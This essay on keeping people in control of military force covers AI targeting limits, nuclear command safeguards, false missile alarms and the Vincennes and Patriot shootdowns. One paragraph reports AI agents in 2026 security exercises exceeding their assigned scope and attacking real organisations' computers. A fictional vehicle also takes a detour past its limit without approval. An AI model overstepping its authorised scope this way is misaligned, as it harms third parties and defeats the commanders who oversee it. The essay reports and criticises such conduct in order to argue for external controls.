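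Expiry dates help with stale rules if renewal requires a real review. A government could also require that any wartime loosening of limits lapse after a few days unless a minister renews it, and that commanders report how often they use each exception. The minister would then learn of a sudden rise in self-defence strikes while the campaign was still going on.

### What software can and cannot apply

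Software can apply a numerical limit more consistently than people can. If the cut-off is 30, the software refers every strike with an estimate of 30 or more, however tired the staff are. It can apply a map boundary or an expiry time just as consistently. But it checks only the estimate it receives, and an out-of-date database can make that estimate wrong.

Categories of targets are harder to define in advance. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval covers a search for single tanks that may have belonged to it. The White House told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy within 90 days,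 and the essay recommends that the update settle such cases. A clearer definition would help with scattered tanks, but the next battle will produce a case that the definition does not mention.

A human officer who meets such a case can hesitate. On 11 September, the air defence sector received an order to shoot down suspicious aircraft that did not respond. Officers there did not pass it on to the pilots, which made it useless against a real attack but also kept it from pilots who might have met a medical helicopter with a faulty radio. A program given the same order would have applied it to any aircraft that failed to answer.

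More capable AI might recognise that a case is unusual and still exceed its orders. In 2026 AI developers and government testers reported that advanced AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, sometimes went beyond the scope they had been given. In some security exercises they attacked computers that were not part of the test, including those of real organisations. These were computer tasks, some run with safeguards switched off, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for weapons. They are still a reason not to rely on written instructions alone, and to enforce the most important limits with separate software that the agent can't change.

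### Meaningful human command

Some researchers think the military should command a machine as it commands a subordinate, rather than try to control each of its actions. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later can't decide. Commanders would write one before an operation, with expert advice and no time pressure. They would first watch the system in simulation, slowed down if it normally acts too fast to follow and sped up if it spends weeks crossing an ocean. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the machine's actions with the directive.

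The medical comparison is limited because patients accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Medical directives also have a mixed record. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that people predict their own wishes badly and that doctors often don't have the document when they need it. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to be able to intervene and switch a weapon off in time, which a directive written beforehand does not provide.

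*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) bases its version of advance orders on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to work out how. Its best argument is that a machine under constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, while a machine with orders for losing the link can carry on.

In a fictional example of orders issued in advance, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and tells it to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour without waiting. The commander learns of the detour partway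 through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues treat the vehicle's detour as the kind of initiative a good soldier would show. In the story it is, since the soldier could have died if the vehicle had waited. But the vehicle exceeded a limit because its software inferred what the commander wanted, and approval came only after the detour had begun. If a weapon exceeded a limit on civilian deaths in the same way, approval afterwards would not help the people it had killed. The order should therefore specify what a machine must do when it loses contact. It might allow a vehicle carrying a casualty to continue, but it should require a weapon looking for a new target to stop.

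The proposal also assumes that the machine understands what its commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues admit that researchers have not yet defined or measured machine understanding. They also accept that a machine can't share the mutual trust on which mission command depends, but suggest that the commander's confidence in the machine's performance may be enough. That confidence would have to come from tests in conditions like those of the mission. For now, meaningful human command is a sensible way to think about delegation, but it doesn't justify delegating more.

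### Limits set by a supplier

A company that sells AI to the military may also want to set limits in advance. In February 2026, as Just Security notes, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in dispute over the use of its model Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

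The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not unelected suppliers, should decide how to fight, and that a commander should not discover during an operation that a contract forbids the next step. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and aircraft and engine manufacturers routinely set operating limits. A company can also decline to sell a product for a purpose it objects to.

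Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, so the developer's test results should count for a good deal. Whether to allow surveillance of citizens is a political question, and a legislature has a better claim to settle it than a company or a defence minister. A contract is a weak way to impose either of the disputed limits, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that accepts its terms. A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

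## Nuclear weapons: locks, short conferences and predelegation

Governments have worked hardest on civilian control of nuclear weapons, because a single unauthorised use could start a war that nobody can stop. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even if an attack has destroyed most of the government, and they must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem. Most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer from firing also stops a loyal one if everyone who knows the code is dead.

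### Coded locks and the two-person rule

By 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. Members of a congressional committee touring the bases that year saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. These locks sit deep inside the weapon and block its arming circuit until someone enters the right code. Later models disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

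A coded lock protects well against thieves, allied pilots and junior officers, but not against the headquarters that holds the codes. The military also disliked anything that might stop a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, a claim the Air Force later denied. The Navy's missile submarines had no coded locks during the Cold War because a submerged crew might never receive the code.

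The two-person rule covers risks that locks do not. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and each member of the pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman bunker, two officers turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another bunker normally has to do the same. This protects against one officer who is mad, bribed or careless, but not against a valid order based on a mistake, because both officers act on the same message.

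### From a satellite signal to an order

Duty officers handle a warning of attack in stages, bringing in more senior people as the threat looks more real. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this procedure in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* after investigating two false alarms for the Senate. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. Because the two methods rely on different physical effects, the same disturbance is unlikely to fool both.

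Four command posts compared the data: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; and the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. They began with a missile display conference among duty officers. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the last stage, a missile attack conference, included the president.

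| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

In early 1980 the duty officers held about twelve conferences a day, mostly about natural heat sources and sensor adjustments. In 18 months they sent four cases to the second stage and none to the president.

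Military commanders may take some reversible steps before anyone has reached the president, but the procedure leaves the irreversible one to the president. SAC's commander, for example, could order bomber crews to start their engines, which they could shut down again. Hart and Goldwater thought he needed that power because the aircraft would have only a few minutes to escape.

The two-person rule does not apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Officials check only that the order is genuine. The president carries a card of codes and must give the matching reply when an officer at the Pentagon reads out a challenge. The command centre then sends a short coded message, which the launch crews compare with codes from a locked safe.

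Authentication shows who gave an order, but not whether the order is sane or lawful. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order, although he had no clear legal authority to require this.

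Several legislators and scholars have proposed that a nuclear launch require the consent of someone besides the president. Under one scheme, the defence secretary would certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. If missiles were on their way, there would be no time to find these officials, which is the usual objection. But if the United States planned to use nuclear weapons first, the president would choose the moment and a second consent would have little downside, so requiring it in that case seems sensible.

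### Budgeting the minutes

The table below shows how much time a president would have for a decision if American missiles had to launch before the incoming ones landed. The flight times, the ten minutes before radar picks up a land-based missile, and the three-minute assessment are published estimates. The other figures are assumptions, including seven minutes for American missiles to receive the order, launch and get clear.

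| Minutes after launch | Land-based missile, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radar confirms it | 10 | 4 |
| The warning team finishes its assessment | 13 | 7 |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 15 | 9 |
| Last moment to give the order | 23 | 8 |
| Time left to decide | 8 minutes | None |

The eight minutes fit the common estimate of less than ten. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, used a shorter estimate of three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In the submarine case, the president could gain two minutes by acting on the satellite warning alone, but would lose the independent check that makes the warning credible.

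A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves even less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, that a warning system had detected one launched from a submarine off Oregon. A radar had in fact picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom wrote that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", which is less time than the launch procedure alone takes in the table.

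### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders advance authority to respond with nuclear weapons in case the first missile killed him. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), in late 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others.

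Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows that Eisenhower edited the drafts of these instructions himself, tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

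The instructions still gave commanders wide discretion. A commander in Europe could use nuclear weapons in response to a major conventional attack on American forces, so predelegation covered first use as well as retaliation for a nuclear attack.

McGeorge Bundy's *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* summarised the rules for President Johnson in September 1964:

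| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | None, if the delay would make defence impossible | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | The same | Nuclear weapons against military targets at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
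| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | Nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had a greater duty to ask for approval when they expected more harm to civilians. Eisenhower thought the decision "very much less serious" if the weapons would hit only military forces. Later rules similarly required commanders to refer air strikes with high casualty estimates to Washington.

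Bundy had warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander facing a large Russian action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but a year later he recommended an updated version of the instructions to Johnson. Neither man publicly explained why he had accepted the risk, which the public did not know existed. In September 1964 Johnson told an audience in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him to correct the statement, but he did not.

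Four years later Johnson's advisers found a serious fault in the instructions, which his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called "dangerous". Burr (2012) reports in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that an attack that killed the president would have triggered a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was conventional or accidental. Bundy's summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union, so a president who relied on it would not have known that China was a target. In October 1968 Johnson approved a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

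This fault was in the rule itself, so reviewers had years to find it. At least two presidents had approved the instructions. But they were secret, and so few people read them that hardly anyone could object.

Later arrangements are still classified. Blair's research suggests that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

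### November 1979, a test attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed its data into NORAD's live warning display. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to Carter. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD, and their officers noticed in less than a minute that the two did not match. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no missiles. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD gave the all-clear at eight minutes. Independent sensors exposed the error, and the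 conference gave officers a set procedure for comparing them.

Brzezinski came close to waking the president over a false alarm. In a version told by Robert Gates, a former member of his staff, Odom phoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to 9 November, but other accounts say that alarm came during working hours, and the June 1980 alarm began at 2:26 in the morning. On either date, the command posts doubted the warning within minutes, while Brzezinski, who would brief the president, was being told that the attack had grown.

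Nobody fully established the cause. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether human error, a computer fault or both had caused it. Brown had already told Carter that new rules for the test computer had eliminated any chance of a repeat.

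### June 1980, a faulty chip

NORAD checked its lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines in less than two minutes.

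The officers soon suspected an error. NORAD had no sign of an attack, the sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers changed at random and differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure that everyone knew the alarm was false. But calling a conference also triggered automatic precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), by which time a land-based missile would have landed.

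NORAD installed a software trap to catch the fault, but on 6 June the trap failed and SAC's crews started their engines again. The same fault had already appeared for six seconds on 28 May, when one screen showed 9,000 missiles. Switching to a backup computer worked. NORAD's staff had been unable to see what it was sending to the other posts, so NORAD later added a display of those messages. It also changed the message format. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

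Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also feared that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring. Congress had recommended quarterly reports on the system's modernisation, and GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

### September 1983, Petrov's judgement

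The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellites signalled an American missile launch, then four more. The satellites had probably detected sunlight on high clouds rather than rocket engines.

Petrov told his commander that the system was giving false information. In an interview published as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015), he put his chances of being right at about even. He distrusted the satellite system and thought an American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. The ground radars showed nothing, but they would have picked up a real attack only some minutes later, as Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* explains. They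 could not yet confirm or rule out an attack when Petrov made his report, so stopping the false alarm depended on his doubt.

The evidence does not establish that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and the officers there might also have concluded that the alarm was false. But they would have had only a few minutes, and would have found it harder to doubt the alarm if the warning centre had reported that the attack was real.

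### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the machine's error and took no irreversible step. Brown had said much the same about the November 1979 error. The record supports this conclusion for computer faults in peacetime. Both American errors arose between NORAD's computers and the screens, and officers could check the sensors by another route.

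Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these cases, was less reassured. He argued that the false alarms were symptoms of poor design, and that officers might have gone further during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. An overlap with a test was plausible. In mid-March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have shown real launches alongside the false ones, and officers could not have relied on a lack of sensor detections to expose the error.

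There are also too few cases to prove much. The officers handled all four threat assessment conferences without disaster. With only four trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 53%, at 95% confidence. The true rate was surely far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from the system's design, not its record. All four conferences also took place when nobody expected a war. In a crisis like that of October 1962, when a Soviet submarine captain may have believed war had begun, an officer would start with a much stronger suspicion that the missiles were real.

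Sagan is therefore more convincing about crises. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, worried at the time about the officials' "complacency" over false alerts.

### Promises to keep a human in control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement does not define human control or provide for inspections, so neither country can check how the other applies it.

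A month later Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence act. The act states that it is American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. It sets no penalty for breaching this policy.

A White House framework issued in October 2024 with Biden's memorandum on AI and national security had gone further. As DiNapoli quotes it, the framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from "actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the ban survived. The framework depended on the old memorandum, so to remain in force the ban would need to appear in the new one or in a separate order. The defence act does not depend on either memorandum.

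The word "informing" matters because a president can keep full control of the decision and be badly misled. In June 1980 the faulty chip was in the equipment that informed people. A military that holds a dozen conferences a day over harmless signals has a good reason to let software screen the signals first. The Lima statement does not clearly rule out this screening, even if officers then see only what the software passes on.

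The Soviet Union partly automated the order to retaliate. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. If Perimeter lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. The officers still had to decide whether to launch, but they would have had little except the system's readings to judge by.

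### What carries over to other military AI

Locks and dual consent suit nuclear weapons because the weapons are few, the order comes from one place, and nobody expects to give it. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater examined, no American president had to decide whether to launch. A headquarters that makes 100 targeting decisions a day would make about 55,000 in the same time. Its staff could not hold a conference or get a meaningful second consent for each decision.

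A lock makes more sense for activating a system than for firing each shot. A targeting program or a group of armed drones could require a code that covers one area and one type of target and expires after twelve hours. After that, the commander would need new permission to continue, and a captured drone would be useless to the enemy. Dual consent suits decisions that are rare and affect many later ones, such as adding a type of target or lowering the confidence score at which software proposes a strike.

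Requiring a second, independent source of evidence may be the most useful practice to copy. Software could require a recent image as well as a database entry before it proposes a building as a target, as long as the two do not depend on the same outdated records.

Codes bring back the always/never problem, because jamming can block their delivery. A drone searching for vehicles can hold its fire until it has a current code, but a ship's missile defence must keep working without one. Otherwise, an enemy could disable it by jamming the ship's radio.

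## Operators who can stop an automatic weapon

When jamming cuts a warship off from its headquarters, only people on board can stop its missile defences. Navies and armies have relied on automatic weapons supervised by operators for decades, mostly against aircraft and missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to aim and fire by hand. Two American systems, the ship-defence system Aegis and the land-based Patriot, have well-documented failures, including Patriot's at Dhahran in 1991.

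### From detection to launch

In both systems, a radar detects an object and a computer opens a "track", a numbered file of the object's position, speed and height. To identify the object, the system sends a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly or civilian aircraft answers automatically, a method known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The computer can also compare the object's flight path with stored criteria; Patriot's computer, for example, may label a track as a ballistic missile. On Aegis in 1988, the crew had to decide what type of aircraft they were tracking.

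The computer then ranks the tracks by danger, mainly by how soon each could hit something the crew is defending. It assigns a launcher to the most urgent track and calculates when a missile must launch to intercept it. The crew can correct a label or reorder the targets, but the process continues if they do nothing.

In a semi-automatic mode, an operator must press a button or turn a key before the missile launches. In an automatic mode, the computer launches once a track meets the criteria, unless an operator stops it. By changing one setting, a commander can therefore replace the need for an operator's consent with the power to veto a launch. Crews need the automatic mode most when they expect more incoming missiles than they can handle one by one, which is also when they have the least time to use a veto.

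Crews can also run different weapons in different modes. On the cruiser USS *Vincennes* in July 1988, the captain turned a key to fire the long-range missiles, while one of the ship's rapid-fire close-defence guns was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" command active.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven minutes between detection and impact from the ship's data tapes and from testimony. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport used by both airliners and fighter jets. The airliner climbed towards the ship inside its assigned air corridor.

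| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Events on the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | The radar detects the aircraft, which is sending a civilian code |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator sees a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The captain tells his superiors he intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer says it may be an airliner |
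| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire; more warnings go unanswered |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 | A crew member starts reporting a descent, and the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |

By the end of the encounter, the captain's advisers were telling him that an F-14 was diving at the ship. The crew of the *Vincennes* later reported that the target had been at 7,800 feet, descending and flying at 445 knots. The tapes show an airliner climbing at about 380 knots.

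The F-14 label came from a brief reading on a separate IFF display. The operator had pointed the device at the airport and had to adjust its range by hand to follow the aircraft, so the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground.

The reported descent is harder to explain, and neither of two proposed explanations is proven. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. Later analysts have pointed to a change in the airliner's track number. Its old number soon belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away, and one operator called up that aircraft's data for five seconds. Anyone else who used the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height.

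The consoles showed the correct altitude the whole time, but only as a number on a small screen. The large displays in front of the captain could not show altitude, and nothing marked a track as climbing or descending. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the small screen directly in front of him but relied on the shouted reports.

The captain knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds and had less than a minute to make the final decision. His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft nine miles away could still attack from 13,000 feet and this one had not answered any warnings.

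Crowe's argument would excuse firing at almost any silent aircraft that came close. The captain of USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, had similar data but was not in a gunfight. He judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it was not heading for his ship. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight.

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, present the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case of automation bias and write that Aegis misidentified the airliner. The inquiry found instead that an operator supplied the F-14 label and that the officers trusted their colleagues over the machine. Its investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

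The crew's mistaken beliefs about the plane also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal corridor.

### Two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had labelled the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The stored criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were broad enough to include a jet descending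 to land.

Several other checks failed. The Tornado's IFF did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was cut off from the wider air picture, not that it fired by itself.

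The crew had about a minute to decide. The battery was following its rules of engagement for self-defence, as Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament. Its crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado when its path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had ordered launchers kept on standby so that a person would have to act before a missile could launch. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group drawing on a study by the Army psychologist John Hawley, the officer directing the units told them to bring their launchers to ready status, intending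 only to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that this order would let the system fire automatically. The Army's safeguard required a person to order the launchers ready, but it did not require anyone to decide to fire.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures in the war had been largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot faced only nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, a rate invented for illustration, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

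The *Vincennes* crew misread a correct display, and a second look at the altitude would have exposed the error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a display that was wrong, so a second look would have shown the same missile symbol. Clearer displays and more practice help prevent misreading. When the display is wrong, an operator needs either another source of evidence, such as a link to headquarters, or enough time for the machine to correct itself.

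### How well people watch machines

Psychologists began measuring loss of vigilance because wartime radar operators missed faint signals during long watches. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal jumps and press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Patriot operators have a harder task, because a false label may appear only once in months and look the same as a correct one.

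The early experiments on automation bias used flight simulators. In a small 1992 NASA study described by French and Lindsay, an electronic checklist advised flight crews to shut down one engine although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews followed the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a paper checklist. The crews with the electronic version also discussed less information before deciding.

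Linda Skitka and colleagues tested a computer aid in the late 1990s. They told participants that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were fully reliable. Participants noticed 59% of the problems the aid failed to report, while people working without an aid noticed 97% of the same problems.

Later experiments have used military tasks. In a 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to judge from briefly shown images whether a drone's target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in roughly six cases out of ten, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. In another 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust its advice, while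 those who knew a little trusted it too much. This excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most.

The participants in the 2024 studies were members of the public and in no danger, so their error rates can't be applied to a missile crew. But the inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot crews had been trained to trust the system in the same way.

A person who has been watching a machine also needs time to understand a situation before taking over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control of an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The slow responses, which an average would hide, matter most when a missile will launch unless an operator stops it.

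### The five-second proposal

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that Congress require by law at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The minimum would cover attacks on people and on "platforms", such as vehicles and ships, when the decision is not time-critical. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming munitions, much as US policy on autonomous weapons treats some defensive systems separately. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress.

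ARI takes its lower limit from research on drivers. It reports that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal awareness of a situation, and that they gain little after about seven. In the driving study it cites, by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017), 34 people watched animated road scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the cars they remembered on a map and estimated their speeds. Errors in placing the cars stopped falling after 7 to 12 seconds, but speed estimates were still improving at 20. Five seconds may therefore give people a rough idea of where things are but a poor one of how they are moving, which is what the *Vincennes* crew's worst mistake was about.

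The upper limit comes from a Canadian study of combat identification, in which soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds. Those soldiers were working with outdated data, so the study provides little evidence about the harm of giving an operator longer to think about current data.

ARI also cites the loss of the Tornado and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry says about a minute, and its figure deserves more weight because it had access to flight data and witnesses. ARI accepts that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have helped.

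The rule would probably not have applied to the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot's computer had labelled both as incoming missiles, which the proposal exempts. The exemption relies on the computer's label, so it fails when the label is wrong. The captain of the *Vincennes* already had several minutes to decide.

The proposal makes more sense for newer weapons that could pick out a vehicle and attack it in less than a second. Even for those weapons, the law would have to specify how to count several targets at once. If software recommends attacking 30 armed boats and one operator considers each in turn for five seconds, the last decision comes after two and a half minutes. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about three kilometres in that time. If the five-second windows for all 30 boats run at the same time, the operator has an average of a sixth of a second per boat.

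### Judgement in design or at the trigger

Other critics object to relying on late intervention at all. Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that it is the least reliable safeguard in combat. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after hearing that one may carry attackers. Under any rule for when to fire, they will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes hit a harmless van, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Santoro wants the balance between these errors settled in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and built into the system. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing single decisions.

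Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect human approval to become a bottleneck in a fast war. They predict that operators who fall behind will approve decisions in batches, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission. Officials could still claim that a human was in the loop, but the machine would be making the decisions. Hill and Gerras think AI systems able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable.

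One reply, which ARI takes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, is that a person only needs to authorise the target, because many modern weapons already guide themselves after launch. For many uses, waiting for that authorisation would add little delay. This reply works for a few targets but doesn't address Hill and Gerras's worry about hundreds of them.

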